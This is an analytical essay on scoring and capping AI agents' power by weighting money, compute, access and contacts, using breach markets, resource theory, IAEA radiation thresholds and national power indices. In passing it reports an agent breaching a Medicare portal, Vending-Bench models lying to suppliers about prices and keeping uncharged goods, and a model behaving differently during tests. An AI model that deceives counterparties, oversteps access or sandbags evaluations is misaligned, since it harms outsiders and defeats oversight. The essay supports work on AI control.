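Access has no legal market price, but criminals sell it. *All Access Pass* (2021), by the security company KELA, examined more than 1,000 offers of access to organisations' networks made from July 2020 to June 2021. It reported a median asking price of $1,000 and a mean of $5,400. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2021*, which covers much of the same period, reported that a breach cost the organisation $4.24 million on average.

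The two figures are not directly comparable, because IBM studied only organisations that had suffered a breach, and many of the offers may never have led to one. But if one sale in a hundred led to a breach of average cost, the expected loss per sale would be $42,400, about eight times the mean asking price. The gap arises because buyers pay according to what they expect to gain. The victim's costs also include investigators, lost business and days of downtime, most of which are worth nothing to the buyer.

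The table shows the value of P and Q at each of these figures, excluding contacts. The asking prices overstate the value of access to one system, since each is for a foothold in a whole network.

| Value of access to one system | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $26,000 | $3,500 |
| Median asking price, $1,000 | $27,000 | $8,500 |
| Mean asking price, $5,400 | $31,400 | $30,500 |
| Expected loss, $42,400 | $68,400 | $215,500 |

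P ranks higher than Q when valued at either asking price, but Q ranks much higher when valued by expected loss. A company that wants to limit damage should care more about the expected loss, but then it is basing its weights on harm instead of market prices.

Recorded losses can also understate how serious an incident is. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). Pricing access to the portal by those direct effects would give it a low weight, which is hard to reconcile with the government's reaction. A limit also has to account for what the agent could have done with the same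 access.

An agent can make money by harming others. In one Vending-Bench run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. In another run, a supplier matched a quote that the model had made up. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. Each of these raised the agent's balance, but the score doesn't include the supplier's loss.

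### Resources that nobody sells

Q's main asset is its 200 contacts. A company could buy 200 email addresses, but their owners would have no reason to do what a stranger asked. Q's contacts respond because they believe it works for their employer. If someone else bought control of Q, the contacts would trust it only until they found out.

An agent also can't easily buy the help of such people on the open market. In the trial with real businesses, GPT-6.2 Astra spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and won no customers. This is weak evidence, since the trial was short and its rules banned unsolicited messages, but it suggests that the cost of reaching people is a poor guide to the value of people who will act.

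### Filling the gaps with estimates

When a resource has no market price, economists' standard method is to calculate a *shadow price*, which doesn't require anyone to buy or sell the resource. The shadow price is how much the best attainable result would improve with one more unit of the resource, everything else staying the same. For a permission, it is the best attainable result with the permission minus the best attainable result without it.

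Vending-Bench gives a rough example, if we treat an agent's average score as its best attainable result. Without email, an agent can't order stock, so fees would use up its $500 in 250 days and it would end the year with nothing. The email account is therefore worth the agent's whole average score, which is about $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra and $35 for Grok 4.3, an older model. Shadow prices depend on who holds the resource, so no single list of them would be right for every agent.

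Adding these dollar values together also gives the wrong total. An agent that can't restock its machine ends with nothing, just as it does without email, so permission to restock is also worth $15,515 to Astra. Adding the two gives $31,030, twice what the agent earned with both. This happens because email and restocking are *complements*, resources that do more together than the sum of what each does alone. P and Q have a similar problem, since write access to a payment system may be worth far more to an agent whose contacts include the person who approves payments.

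Shadow prices also depend on the goal. Permission to edit payroll records is worth nothing to an agent whose only goal is to train a model, but a great deal to one whose goal is to divert salaries. To set the prices, a company would have to average over possible goals, as Turner and colleagues do in their definition of power, and know what each agent could achieve with and without each permission. If it knew that, it could measure power directly, without prices.

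Insurance premiums look more practical, because an insurer that sets them too low loses money. Before the insurer adds its costs and profit, a premium is roughly the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. But it reflects only the losses the policy covers, which may exclude harm to outsiders and anything above a maximum payout. It also depends on the owner's safeguards, so an agent could appear less powerful because its owner keeps good backups.

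The chance of a loss is also hard to estimate for new kinds of agent. P and Q tie when the premium for access to one system is $5,625, which corresponds to a yearly breach chance of about 1 in 750 if a breach costs $4.24 million. An insurer that put the chance at 1 in 1,000 would charge $4,240 and rank P first, while one that put it at 1 in 500 would charge $8,480 and rank Q first. Telling those two estimates apart would take a year of records from thousands of similar systems, and companies might have replaced the agents by then.

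## Ranking resources by what can be exchanged for what

Prices and premiums depend on someone being willing to trade or insure. Thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, ranks things by which can be converted into which others. Engineers first asked how much work they could get from hot and cold bodies. Physicists have since asked similar questions about chemicals, communication channels and quantum states, and a general theory of resources has grown partly out of that work.

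### The convertibility order

Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens (2014), in *A mathematical theory of resources*, start from a *convertibility order*, in which resource x ranks at least as high as y if there is a way to turn x into y. Every resource ranks at least as high as itself, and if x can become y and y can become z, then x can become z.

In one of their examples, a resource is a number of apples and a number of bananas, and the only thing anyone can do is eat them. Three apples and four bananas can become one apple and four bananas, but never four apples. One basket therefore ranks above another only if it has at least as many of each fruit.

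If agents could only give up resources, neither P nor Q could match the other's holdings. P would need four more systems and 190 more contacts to match Q, and Q would need another $18,000 and 1,500 GPU-hours to match P.

Trade makes more comparisons possible. Suppose an agent can buy compute at $3 per GPU-hour and resell it at $2. P has $18,000 more than Q, and could resell its 1,500 extra GPU-hours for $3,000. It could therefore match Q's holdings if the systems and contacts it lacks cost at most $21,000 to acquire. To match P's holdings, Q would need $18,000 in cash and $4,500 to buy compute, so it would have to raise at least $22,500 from its extra systems and contacts. If those extras would cost more than $21,000 to acquire but bring in less than $22,500, P and Q remain incomparable.

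### One number or a family

A *monotone* M assigns each resource a number that never rises under conversion. If x can become y, then M(x) ≥ M(y), so x cannot become y if M(x) is lower than M(y). A higher M(x) doesn't prove that the conversion is possible.

A single score can't represent incomparable bundles, because it always ranks one of two agents at or above the other. If neither agent's bundle can be converted into the other's, the score implies a conversion that doesn't exist. In *Monotones in General Resource Theories*, Gonda and Spekkens (2019) recall that researchers sometimes looked for "one measure to rule them all". They call this a mistake unless every pair of resources is comparable, and regard any one measure as an incomplete description of the order.

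Several monotones together can do better. A family of them is *complete* if x can become y exactly when every monotone in the family gives x at least as high a value as y. Coecke and colleagues prove that every convertibility order has a complete family, and the proof is short. For each resource i, define

M_i(x) = 1 if x can become i, and 0 otherwise.

Each M_i is a monotone, meaning that no conversion raises it from 0 to 1. If x can become y and y can become i, then x can become i, so M_i(x) is already 1 whenever M_i(y) is 1. The family is also complete, meaning that every impossible conversion would raise at least one M_i. If x cannot become y, then M_y(x) is 0 and M_y(y) is 1.

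This family has one member for every resource. For agents, that means one yes-or-no test for every possible bundle of resources, which only restates the list of possible conversions. Coecke and colleagues say the interesting question is whether a smaller family would be enough. If agents can only give up resources, and all systems and all contacts are interchangeable, four numbers suffice, namely the amounts of money and compute and the counts of systems and contacts. Separate limits cap each of these four numbers.

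Ranking resources by what can be exchanged for what doesn't determine how they add up when agents combine them. Coecke and colleagues compare food with proficiency in arithmetic and biology. Both have the same order, but two baskets of food add up, whereas a team is only as proficient in each subject as its best member. Money adds up like food, but access is more like proficiency, since two agents with the same password can't reach any more systems than one. Coecke and colleagues suspect that sums suit resources like food and maximums suit resources like proficiency, so a score that adds up everything a group of agents holds would overstate the group's access.

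Access can also act as a *catalyst*, which makes a conversion possible without being used up. For example, permission to order cloud services lets an agent turn money into compute repeatedly.

### Entropy as a single number

The best-known success of this approach is entropy. In *The entropy concept for non-equilibrium states*, Lieb and Yngvason (2013) summarise how they derived it from a convertibility order on equilibrium states, which are states that have settled down. State Y is accessible from state X if some process can turn X into Y with no lasting effect on the surroundings except possibly raising or lowering a weight, which represents mechanical work. Stirring cold water warms it, so warm water is accessible from cold water, but no process of this kind turns the warm water back into cold.

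Lieb and Yngvason require six conditions:

- Every state is accessible from itself.
- Conversions chain together.
- Two conversions can take place side by side.
- A conversion that works for a system also works for a larger or smaller copy of it.
- Splitting a system and recombining it makes no difference.
- If a conversion works with the help of an arbitrarily small extra system, it works without one.

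They also require the *comparison property*, which means that for any two states of a compound system made of scaled copies of the original, at least one must be accessible from the other.

To measure entropy, they choose two reference states, X₀ and X₁, such that X₁ is accessible from X₀ but not the other way round. They then imagine a mixture in which a share λ of the system is in state X₁ and the rest is in X₀. For a state X between the two,

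S(X) = the largest λ for which the mixture can become X
= the smallest λ for which X can become the mixture.

The conditions guarantee that these two values are equal. If the value is 0.3, X has an entropy of 0.3 and is interchangeable with a system that is 30% in state X₁ and 70% in state X₀.

For states made of the same ingredients, X can then become Y exactly when X's entropy is no greater than Y's, or S(X) ≤ S(Y). Entropy never falls under these conversions, so its negative is a monotone, and this single monotone forms a complete family. Choosing different reference states changes only the zero point and the unit, like switching between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The possible conversions determine the rest of the scale, so nobody has to choose weights.

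The comparison property is a strong requirement. Lieb and Yngvason didn't want to assume it, so they derived it from simpler assumptions, including some about how bodies reach thermal equilibrium. That derivation is the most complex part of their work, and no similar argument exists for an agent's money, access and contacts. The definition also places no limit on the work a process may use, but an agent's budget is one of the things a power score has to measure.

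Even when everything is comparable, a single additive score may not exist. *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* (2015) gives the example of an order based on one quantity, with a second used only to break ties. Suppose a company ranks agents by how many systems they can change, and considers money only if those numbers are equal. It can compare any two agents, but no weighted sum reproduces its ranking. If one system adds as much to the score as $1 million, an agent with an extra $2 million scores higher than one with an extra system. Lieb and Yngvason's sixth condition rules out orders of this kind.

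### When the single number fails

To show what happens outside equilibrium, Lieb and Yngvason use two identical pieces of copper joined by a thin layer that conducts heat slowly. At first, they allow only two operations, rubbing a piece to warm it and letting heat flow through the layer.

Suppose one piece of a block is at 200 kelvin and the other is at 800. Someone could make this state from a block at a uniform 200 kelvin by rubbing one piece. If left alone, the block settles at 500 kelvin. But the original two-temperature state is incomparable with a block at a uniform 300 kelvin, because neither can be turned into the other. Rubbing can't cool a piece from 300 to 200 kelvin, and heat flow can't bring the hot piece below 500.

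The uneven block therefore has two entropies. The lower one, S₋, is the largest entropy of any equilibrium state that can become the block. The upper one, S₊, is the smallest entropy of any equilibrium state that the block can become. In this example, S₋ is the entropy of a uniform block at 200 kelvin, and S₊ is the entropy of a uniform block at 500 kelvin. Any measure that agrees with ordinary entropy at equilibrium and never decreases when one state is converted into another must lie between S₋ and S₊. Lieb and Yngvason prove that the two are equal for every state only if all states are comparable, which they consider implausible for non-equilibrium states in general.

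A better tool can close the gap. If someone can separate the two pieces and run an ideal heat engine between them, both pieces end up at 400 kelvin and the engine lifts a weight. Because the process is reversible, the uneven block can be converted into a uniform block at 400 kelvin and back, so it has a single entropy again.

Very small systems are another exception. *The second laws of quantum thermodynamics* (2013) finds that they obey a family of second laws, each with its own quantity that can never increase. For large systems with only short-range correlations, these laws reduce to the ordinary second law. The number of laws also depends on the rules for the machine that carries out the conversion. According to *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* (2025), one law is enough if the machine is allowed to stay correlated with the system afterwards.

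Sometimes no finite set of monotones is enough to determine which resources can be exchanged for which. Datta, Ganardi and colleagues (2022), in *Is there a finite complete set of monotones in any quantum resource theory?*, prove this for several quantum resources, including entanglement, a link between separated quantum systems that is useful for communication. Their result covers monotones that vary smoothly and are zero only for worthless states.

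The proof compares a noisy state with some entanglement to a noise-free state with very little. For any finite list of such monotones, the noise-free state can have so little entanglement that it scores lower on every one. Judged by those scores, the noisy state should be convertible into the noise-free one, but that conversion is impossible. A resource can therefore be tiny on every scale and still be impossible to obtain for someone who holds plenty of something else. This doesn't mean that agents need infinitely many measures.

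### What a bundle costs and what it yields

Trading compute raises the same problem as the copper block. With $3,000, an agent can buy 1,000 GPU-hours at $3 each, but if it resells them at $2 each, it gets back only $2,000.

Gonda (2021), in *Resource Theories as Quantale Modules*, describes two ways to measure a resource against a standard such as a currency. Its *cost* is the smallest amount of the currency that can become the resource, and its *yield* is the largest amount that the resource can become. Gonda and Spekkens point out that S₋ and S₊ are a yield and a cost of this kind, with equilibrium states as the currency. For an agent with m dollars and c GPU-hours,

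cost = m + 3c
yield = m + 2c.

Any monotone that counts cash at face value must assign the bundle a value from m + 2c to m + 3c. An agent with m + 3c dollars can buy the bundle, so the bundle can't be worth more than that. An agent with the bundle can exchange it for m + 2c dollars, so it can't be worth less than that.

The table shows how this works for P and Q's money and compute, and for two simpler bundles.

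| | Yield | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| P's money and compute | $24,000 | $26,000 |
| Q's money and compute | $3,000 | $3,500 |
| $3,000 in cash | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 1,200 GPU-hours | $2,400 | $3,600 |

P's yield is well above Q's cost, so P could exchange its money and compute for Q's and have plenty left over. The last two bundles are incomparable because the cash buys only 1,000 GPU-hours and the compute sells for only $2,400.

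For money and compute alone, cost and yield form a complete family. Comparing costs determines whether the agent can afford a conversion that requires buying compute, and comparing yields determines whether it can afford one that requires selling compute.

The buying and selling prices of compute can be replaced by a single price only if they are equal. *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* proves a general version of this, assuming that money can buy everything and that unwanted resources can be discarded freely. A single value can then describe large-scale conversions if and only if the rates for a round trip multiply to 1. Here, a dollar buys a third of a GPU-hour and a GPU-hour sells for $2, so the product is 2/3. If the agent could resell compute for $3, the product would be 1 and both formulas would become m + 3c.

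The theorem uses the best rates available to someone who trades in bulk and can borrow catalysts. The same paper suggests that the gap between buying and selling prices might close for a business that can do both. A single agent may get worse rates. If a supplier rents compute only in blocks of 1,000 GPU-hours for $3,000, an agent with $1,500 can't buy any, but two such agents can split a block. Scores based on what each could buy alone would understate what they can buy together.

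A company that wants to cap money and compute together should use cost, because cost reflects how much compute the agent could end up with. A $3,000 cap on yield would let an agent hold 1,500 GPU-hours, while the same cap on cost would limit it to 1,000, the most that $3,000 in cash can buy.

With more resources, cost and yield are no longer enough to determine what can be exchanged for what. Suppose a permission, like a GPU-hour, costs $3 and sells for $2. The two have the same cost and yield, but an agent can't exchange one for the other, because the $2 from selling the GPU-hour won't buy the permission. If compute, access and contacts each had a fixed buying price and a fixed selling price, there would be eight totals to compare, one for each combination of buying and selling prices across the three resources.

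Some of Q's contacts may be impossible to buy or sell. The range is almost useless for such contacts, because their yield is zero and their cost is infinite.

### Risk measures that give a set

Finance has a similar problem when trading is expensive. A standard risk measure gives the amount of cash that a firm must set aside to make a risky position acceptable. Jouini, Meddeb and Touzi replace this amount with a set in *Vector-valued coherent risk measures* (2004). The risk of a position is then the set of all portfolios that would cover it (*Time consistency of dynamic risk measures in markets with transaction costs*, 2012). Hamel and Heyde developed the theory further in 2010, and with Rudloff they applied it to markets with trading costs in *Set-valued risk measures for conical market models* (2010).

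For example, suppose a firm may have to deliver either 1,000 GPU-hours or $2,500 in cash, and doesn't yet know which. At the same buying and selling prices as before, a reserve of m dollars and c GPU-hours covers both possibilities if

m + 3c ≥ 3,000 and m + 2c ≥ 2,500.

The firm could hold $3,000 in cash, 1,250 GPU-hours, or a mix of $1,500 and 500 GPU-hours. With the mixed reserve, it could buy another 500 GPU-hours for $1,500, giving it 1,000, or sell its 500 for $1,000, giving it $2,500 in cash. All three reserves would work, but they don't have the same dollar value. At the buying price of $3 per GPU-hour, the mixed reserve is worth $3,000 and the all-compute reserve is worth $3,750. At the selling price of $2, both are worth $2,500, which is less than the $3,000 cash reserve.

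If the firm could buy and sell compute at the same price, say $2.50, the two conditions would reduce to m + 2.5c ≥ 2,500. One number would then be enough, because any reserve worth at least $2,500 would cover the risk.

A company could describe a dangerous task in the same way, by listing all the bundles that would let an agent carry it out. It could then check whether an agent has one of these bundles or could get one by exchanging what it has. This avoids choosing a price for each resource, but the company has to know which exchanges the agent can make.

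### Exchange rates depend on the agent

Gonda notes that, for a single agent in a market, the theory's conversions are the exchanges available to that agent at that time. Those exchanges depend on the agent's skill. In Andon Labs' vending-machine test, GPT-6 Astra ended with about two-thirds more money than Claude Opus 5.5 after starting with the same resources. The test covers only one simulated business and doesn't measure how well models turn money into access, but it shows that agents can get very different results from the same resources.

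Skill can also change how the agents rank. P can match Q's holdings if it can acquire four more systems and 190 more contacts for $21,000. A weak model might fail to do so at any price. A stronger one might find security flaws in the systems and win over the contacts for less than $21,000, which would place P above Q even though neither agent's holdings had changed.

A more skilled agent can also invalidate a score that used to work. If it negotiates a price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, it can turn $3,000 into 1,200 GPU-hours. The formula m + 3c values those hours at $3,600, so the agent has raised its score by trading, and the formula is no longer a monotone. An agent with $3,000 would be within a $3,000 cap but could then buy more compute than the cap was meant to allow.

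How resources rank depends as much on which means are permitted as on skill. In Gonda's example, two people share entangled quantum systems, and the ranking of those systems depends on whether the two may communicate or may only share random numbers in advance. A company's rules might similarly allow an agent to buy compute from an approved supplier but forbid it to borrow a colleague's password. A ranking based on permitted exchanges describes an agent that follows the rules, so it is not enough for setting a limit on power, which also has to work for an agent that breaks them.

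Extra skill and means make more conversions possible without ruling any out, so an agent needs less to obtain a resource and gets more from converting it. The gap between those two amounts may even close, as it did for the copper block with the heat engine. A very capable agent might therefore be easier to describe with a single number, but the company would have to estimate that number again for each new model.

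A separate cap on GPU-hours needs no exchange rate if the computing provider enforces it, and neither does a cap on access if the systems themselves refuse further permissions. But a more capable model can do more with the same resources, so caps that were tight enough for one model may be too loose for its successor.

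## Weighting each resource by the worst it could do

A company limits an agent's power in order to prevent harm, so it could weight each resource by the harm it makes possible. Regulators already do this with radioactive materials. A single storeroom in a hospital, factory or laboratory may contain several kinds. To decide how well to guard the room, regulators add up its contents without using market prices or considering whether one material can be exchanged for another.

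### Dangerous quantities

Amounts of radioactive material are measured by activity, in becquerels. One becquerel is one atomic decay per second, and a terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion becquerels. The same activity can be far more dangerous in one material than in another. Caesium-137, which is used in industrial gauges, can cause lasting injury if someone carries 0.1 TBq of it in a pocket. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, is comparably dangerous only at about 2,000 TBq.

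Both figures are *D-values* from the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Dangerous quantities of radioactive material (D-values)* (2006). The D-value of a radionuclide (a radioactive form of an element) is the amount of radioactivity that, if uncontrolled, could in a reasonable scenario kill someone or cause a permanent injury that lowers their quality of life. The agency avoided overly cautious assumptions because they can waste resources and exaggerate the risk. It warns that smaller amounts could still injure someone who deliberately swallowed them.

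The IAEA considers six scenarios. In two, the source stays intact, and a person either carries it in a pocket or spends days or weeks in the same room. In the other four, the material has dispersed, and a person breathes it in, swallows it, gets it on their skin or stands in a room full of radioactive gas. For each scenario that applies, the IAEA starts from a dose that causes severe injury and calculates how much radioactivity would deliver it. The lowest result for an intact source is D1, the lowest for dispersed material is D2, and the D-value is the lower of the two.

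| | Intact, D1 (TBq) | Dispersed, D2 (TBq) | D-value (TBq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Cobalt-60 | 0.03 | 30 | 0.03 |
| Iodine-125 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tritium | unlimited | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Dividing a source's activity, A, by its D-value gives a number without units. The IAEA's *Categorization of radioactive sources* (2003) uses this ratio to sort sources into five categories:

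- Category 1: A/D of 1,000 or more
- Category 2: from 10 up to 1,000
- Category 3: from 1 up to 10
- Category 4: from 0.01 up to 1
- Category 5: below 0.01, but above the level at which regulation starts

The boundary at 1 follows from the definition of a D-value. The IAEA chose 10 because a source that strong could be life-threatening in a relatively short time. It set the boundaries at 1,000 and 0.01 from operating experience, past accidents and professional judgement. It also overrides the ratio in some cases. For example, it puts all fixed level gauges, which measure how full a tank is, in Category 3, although a few contain enough cobalt-60 to qualify for Category 2.

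### Adding fractions of a threshold

For a mixture, the IAEA divides each amount by its own D-value and adds the results:

total = A₁/D₁ + A₂/D₂ + A₃/D₃ + …

The subscripts number the materials in the mixture. Suppose a storeroom contains 0.07 TBq of caesium-137 and 0.015 TBq of cobalt-60. The caesium is at 0.07/0.1 = 0.7 of its threshold and the cobalt is at 0.015/0.03 = 0.5. Each source alone is in Category 4, but their ratios add up to 1.2, which puts the two together in Category 3.

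Regulators can apply the same rule with stricter or looser thresholds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix A to Part 37* sets its Category 2 thresholds at ten times the D-value and applies its requirements when the sum reaches 1. *Radionuclides of Concern*, from North Carolina's health department, gives an example with three sources at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 of their thresholds. None would need extra security alone, but together they do because the sum is 1.7.

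NCDHHS counts sources together if getting past one barrier, such as the locked door to a room, would give access to all of them. Sources in a locked safe inside that room count separately, unless the safe and the room are open at the same time. A company could apply this test to agents by adding up the resources of all the agents that an attacker could control with one stolen password.

The sum can overstate the danger of a mixture. Suppose a mixture contains 0.05 TBq of caesium-137 and 0.1 TBq of iodine-125, each half its D-value, so that the sum is 1. If both sources are intact, the caesium is at half its D1 and the iodine at a hundredth of its own, for a total of 0.51. If both have dispersed, the total is about 0.50. The sum reaches 1 only because it uses the worst case for each source, which is intact for the caesium and dispersed for the iodine.

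As long as doses add up, the sum never understates the danger. The D-value is the lowest amount from any scenario, so A/D is at least as large as the fraction for any single scenario. If the sum is below 1, the mixture is below the danger level in all of them. Because the rule is this cautious, it also restricts some mixtures that would be safe.

These weights are easier to defend than those in MACHIAVELLI or AIVSS. Every D-value refers to the same kind of harm, so half a D-value of caesium and half a D-value of cobalt are each half the amount that could cause a severe injury. Doses to the same part of the body roughly add up. The list of materials is fixed, and their physics is well known. An intact source gives off the same radiation whoever owns it.

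### How much the scenario matters

Even with known physics, a D-value depends heavily on the scenario. Padilla, Olivas and colleagues (2022), in *Calculation of Dangerous Values for Radionuclides Considered by the IAEA Code of Conduct*, repeated the calculation for caesium-137 at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. In the pocket scenario, a person carries the source for 10 hours, or 36,000 seconds. The harmful dose is 25 grays (the gray is the unit of absorbed radiation), which is enough to kill soft tissue. Each becquerel delivers 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ grays per second, so the dangerous activity is

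25 / (36,000 × 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 1.18 × 10¹¹ becquerels, or 0.118 TBq.

The IAEA rounds this to 0.1. The other scenarios give much higher figures. Some of these are ranges because the IAEA uses two methods, one based on expert judgement and the other on the dose expected to harm 5% of the people exposed.

| Scenario for caesium-137 | Dangerous activity (TBq) |
|---|---|
| Carrying it in a pocket | 0.118 |
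| Staying in the same room | 0.289 |
| Breathing it in | 20.7 to 25.3 |
| Getting it on the skin | 31.6 to 55.6 |
| Swallowing it | 87.0 |

The highest figure is more than 700 times the lowest. The D-value is the lowest figure, so large errors in the others often don't matter. The figures for inhaling caesium could be 100 times too high without affecting the result. But leaving out a worse scenario would make the D-value too high. The IAEA left out non-fatal harm to a foetus because it judged that such cases would be very rare. Including it would have made the D1-values about ten times lower.

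The total also depends on the details of the worst scenario. If the person emptied the pocket after four hours, the figure for the pocket scenario would rise to 0.294 TBq, and the room scenario would become the worst case. With Padilla and colleagues' figures for the room scenario, the caesium and cobalt in the storeroom would add up to only 0.46 instead of 1.2.

Padilla and colleagues think the D-value system suits safety well, especially when they compare it with past accidents. They are less sure about its use for security, where the source's physical and chemical form matters more, and suggest that the room scenario may suit deliberate harm better than the pocket scenario. The right weights therefore depend on whether the regulator is worried about an accident or an attack.

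### Thresholds for an agent

A company would first choose a harm, then estimate how much money alone would be enough to cause it, and do the same for compute, access and contacts. These thresholds would replace the reference amounts, and the score would be the sum of the fractions. Choosing a harm gives the company a basis for setting each reference amount. In the first comparison of P and Q, there was no good reason to set the money reference at $40,000 rather than $35,000.

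Suppose the harm is a loss of $90,000 to the company. An agent could cause it by wasting $90,000, or 30,000 GPU-hours at $3 each. The company has to guess how many systems or contacts would be enough, and here it guesses 8 systems and 400 people. The table also gives thresholds for a different harm, an unapproved training run of 2,500 GPU-hours. The thresholds for access and contacts are unlimited for that harm, assuming that none of the systems or people can supply computing power.

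| | Money | Compute (GPU-hours) | Access (systems) | Contacts | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of $90,000 | $90,000 | 30,000 | 8 | 400 | 0.44 | 1.16 |
| Unapproved training run | $7,500 | 2,500 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.47 | 0.47 |

Q exceeds the limit for the financial loss, although none of its holdings reaches the threshold for that resource. For the training run, P is well over the limit and Q is under it. The sum is exact for the training run because money can buy compute. An agent scores 1 when its money and compute together cost $7,500, as the previous section defines cost.

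The guess about access is the weakest part of the table. The IAEA sets a separate threshold for each radionuclide, and a company would need a separate threshold for each permission, since permission to release payments might be enough on its own to cause the whole loss. But a company's permissions change whenever it installs new software, so its list would never be as stable as the list of radionuclides.

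The company could estimate a threshold by giving an agent more and more of one resource in a sealed test environment until it caused a simulated version of the harm. The company could borrow the IAEA's 5% standard and look for the amount at which the agent succeeds in one run out of twenty. Even if the agent never succeeded, the company would need 59 runs to be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 5%. It would have to repeat this for every resource and every harm.

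### Choosing the harm

Radiation regulators also disagree about which harms to count. The categories in the IAEA's 2005 safety guide, *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*, don't count cancers that develop later, or social and economic damage. The guide leaves out clean-up costs because they vary between countries. *Radioactive Sources* (2021), a report by the US National Academies, finds that releases too small to cause severe injuries can still have serious and lasting social and economic consequences. It recommends that regulators consider including these consequences and later cancers in their categories.

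Weights designed for one purpose may be wrong for another, even within the same field. The IAEA considered basing its categories on its existing limits for transporting radioactive material but decided against it, partly because those limits include artificial cut-offs for some radionuclides.

A company could respond by giving each agent a separate score for each harm and requiring every score to stay below 1. It could still report one number, the highest score, which would be 3.47 for P and 1.16 for Q. This number is below 1 only if all the scores are, so it works as a limit.

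This weighting works less well for comparing agents. P's higher number doesn't mean it is more dangerous than Q, because an unapproved training run may matter much less to the company than losing $90,000. To rank the two agents, the company would have to judge how bad each harm is. It also has to think of the harms in advance, and an agent with a low score could still be capable of one the company missed.

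### Harmless alone, harmful together

The sum fails when resources are complements. Suppose a company requires someone with the right credentials to submit any change to an important system, and an administrator to approve it. An agent can make a change only if it has the credentials and can persuade the administrator. No amount of either resource is enough alone, so both thresholds are infinite and neither resource adds anything to the score. An agent with both would score zero, although it could make the change.

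The sum is reliable if mixing harmless bundles always produces another harmless bundle. Under that condition, any bundle with a score below 1 is harmless, because it is a mixture of harmless amounts of single resources. Radioactive materials meet the condition when doses add up, since half of one safe amount and half of another can't deliver more than a safe dose. The condition fails for credentials combined with a persuadable administrator.

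Radioactive materials have complements as well. Americium-241 has a D1 of 8 TBq, but when it is mixed with beryllium, its radiation makes the beryllium release neutrons, and D1 falls to 1 TBq. Ordinary beryllium isn't radioactive and has no D-value, so adding fractions would miss this effect, and the IAEA therefore lists the mixture as a separate material. The americium's D-value is 0.06 TBq with or without beryllium, because the worst case is breathing it in.

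A company could similarly add terms for pairs of resources. Suppose tests showed that 2 systems and 40 contacts together were enough to cause the $90,000 loss. With thresholds of 8 systems and 400 contacts, the plain sum is only 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. If x is the access fraction and y the contacts fraction, the formula

x + y + 26xy

raises this to 1. With the extra term, P's score rises from 0.44 to 0.52, while Q's rises from 1.16 to 9.29. For the credentials and the administrator, x and y are both zero, so the product adds nothing. The company would have to add a full point whenever an agent has both, which amounts to a rule that forbids the combination.

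Four resources form only six pairs, but 400 separate permissions form 79,800. Testing each pair 59 times would take about 4.7 million runs. Some harms might need three permissions together, and there are more than 10 million ways to choose three from 400. The IAEA can handle its neutron-producing mixtures individually because its table has only two of them. A company would have to choose which combinations to test, and would probably miss some harmful ones.

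### Thresholds that fall as models improve

A new model may need less money, fewer permissions or fewer contacts to cause the same harm, whereas caesium-137 will be no more dangerous per becquerel next year. If all the thresholds for the $90,000 loss fell by 60%, P's score would rise from 0.44 to 1.10, which is over the limit. The thresholds for money and compute would fall only if the agent could do more damage by using these resources, for example to attack other systems, than by wasting them.

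The thresholds could be revised for every new model, but this would have to happen faster than radiation regulators revise their limits. According to WNTI (2025), an industry body for nuclear transport, the IAEA published new transport rules in December 2025, with many changes to the limits for individual radionuclides, four years after the review formally began. A company that took that long to revise its thresholds would be using ones measured on models it no longer ran.

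Faster tests can still be inaccurate, because a model may behave differently during a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with its vending machine. If a model held back in the same way while the company was measuring its thresholds, the thresholds would look higher than they are.

The company could instead leave a margin for future models. The IAEA does something similar for materials that decay into more harmful ones by basing the D-value on the most dangerous mixture that will form within ten years. It can calculate that mixture because the rates of decay are known, but nobody can calculate what next year's model will be able to do. A large margin also restricts agents that are safe today. If the company cut every threshold for the $90,000 loss to a quarter of its current value, P would score 1.76 and would have to give up about 43% of its holdings immediately.

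## Fitting weights to outcomes: indices of national power

A company could also choose its weights by looking at what agents with different resources have achieved. Nobody has long records of this for AI agents, but political scientists have records of two centuries of wars and disputes between states. States have soldiers, factories and people in very different proportions, and scholars have often combined these into a single power score.

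### Six shares with equal weights

The most widely used score is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a dataset from a long-running project on conflict, gives it for every state from 1816 to 2022. It has six components: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. If x_k is a state's amount of component k and T_k is the total for all states, then

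CINC = (1/6) × the sum, over the six components, of x_k / T_k.

A state that held everything would score 1. The United States in 1945 has the highest score on record, according to the *cow_nmc* documentation for peacesciencer, a software package that supplies the data.

The index goes back to a 1972 study by Singer, Bremer and Stuckey. It averages six components, two each for military, industrial and demographic capability, so each dimension makes up a third of the score. Correlates of War describes the averaging but gives no reason for the equal weights. Equal weights aren't neutral, because each dimension's share depends on which components are included. City dwellers, for example, count under both urban and total population. Without the urban component, population would make up a fifth of the score instead of a third.

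CINC uses world totals as its reference amounts. This removes the units, since a state's share of military spending is the same in dollars as in pounds, but it makes each state's score depend on what all the others hold. Agents' scores would depend on each other's holdings in the same way if the reference amounts in the first table for P and Q were the totals held by all of a company's agents. A third agent could then put P ahead of Q by spending $5,000.

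The average is also sensitive to errors in a single component. A typo in an early version of the data gave Russia about 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of 1 million. Correcting that one value out of 72,000 lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

Some rankings are hard to believe even when the data are right. Israel scored well below Egypt in 1967, the year it defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days. China has scored above the United States since the mid-1990s, when the American economy was about nine times as large at market exchange rates. In 2012, China scored 0.218 and the United States scored 0.139.

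### The cost of a large population

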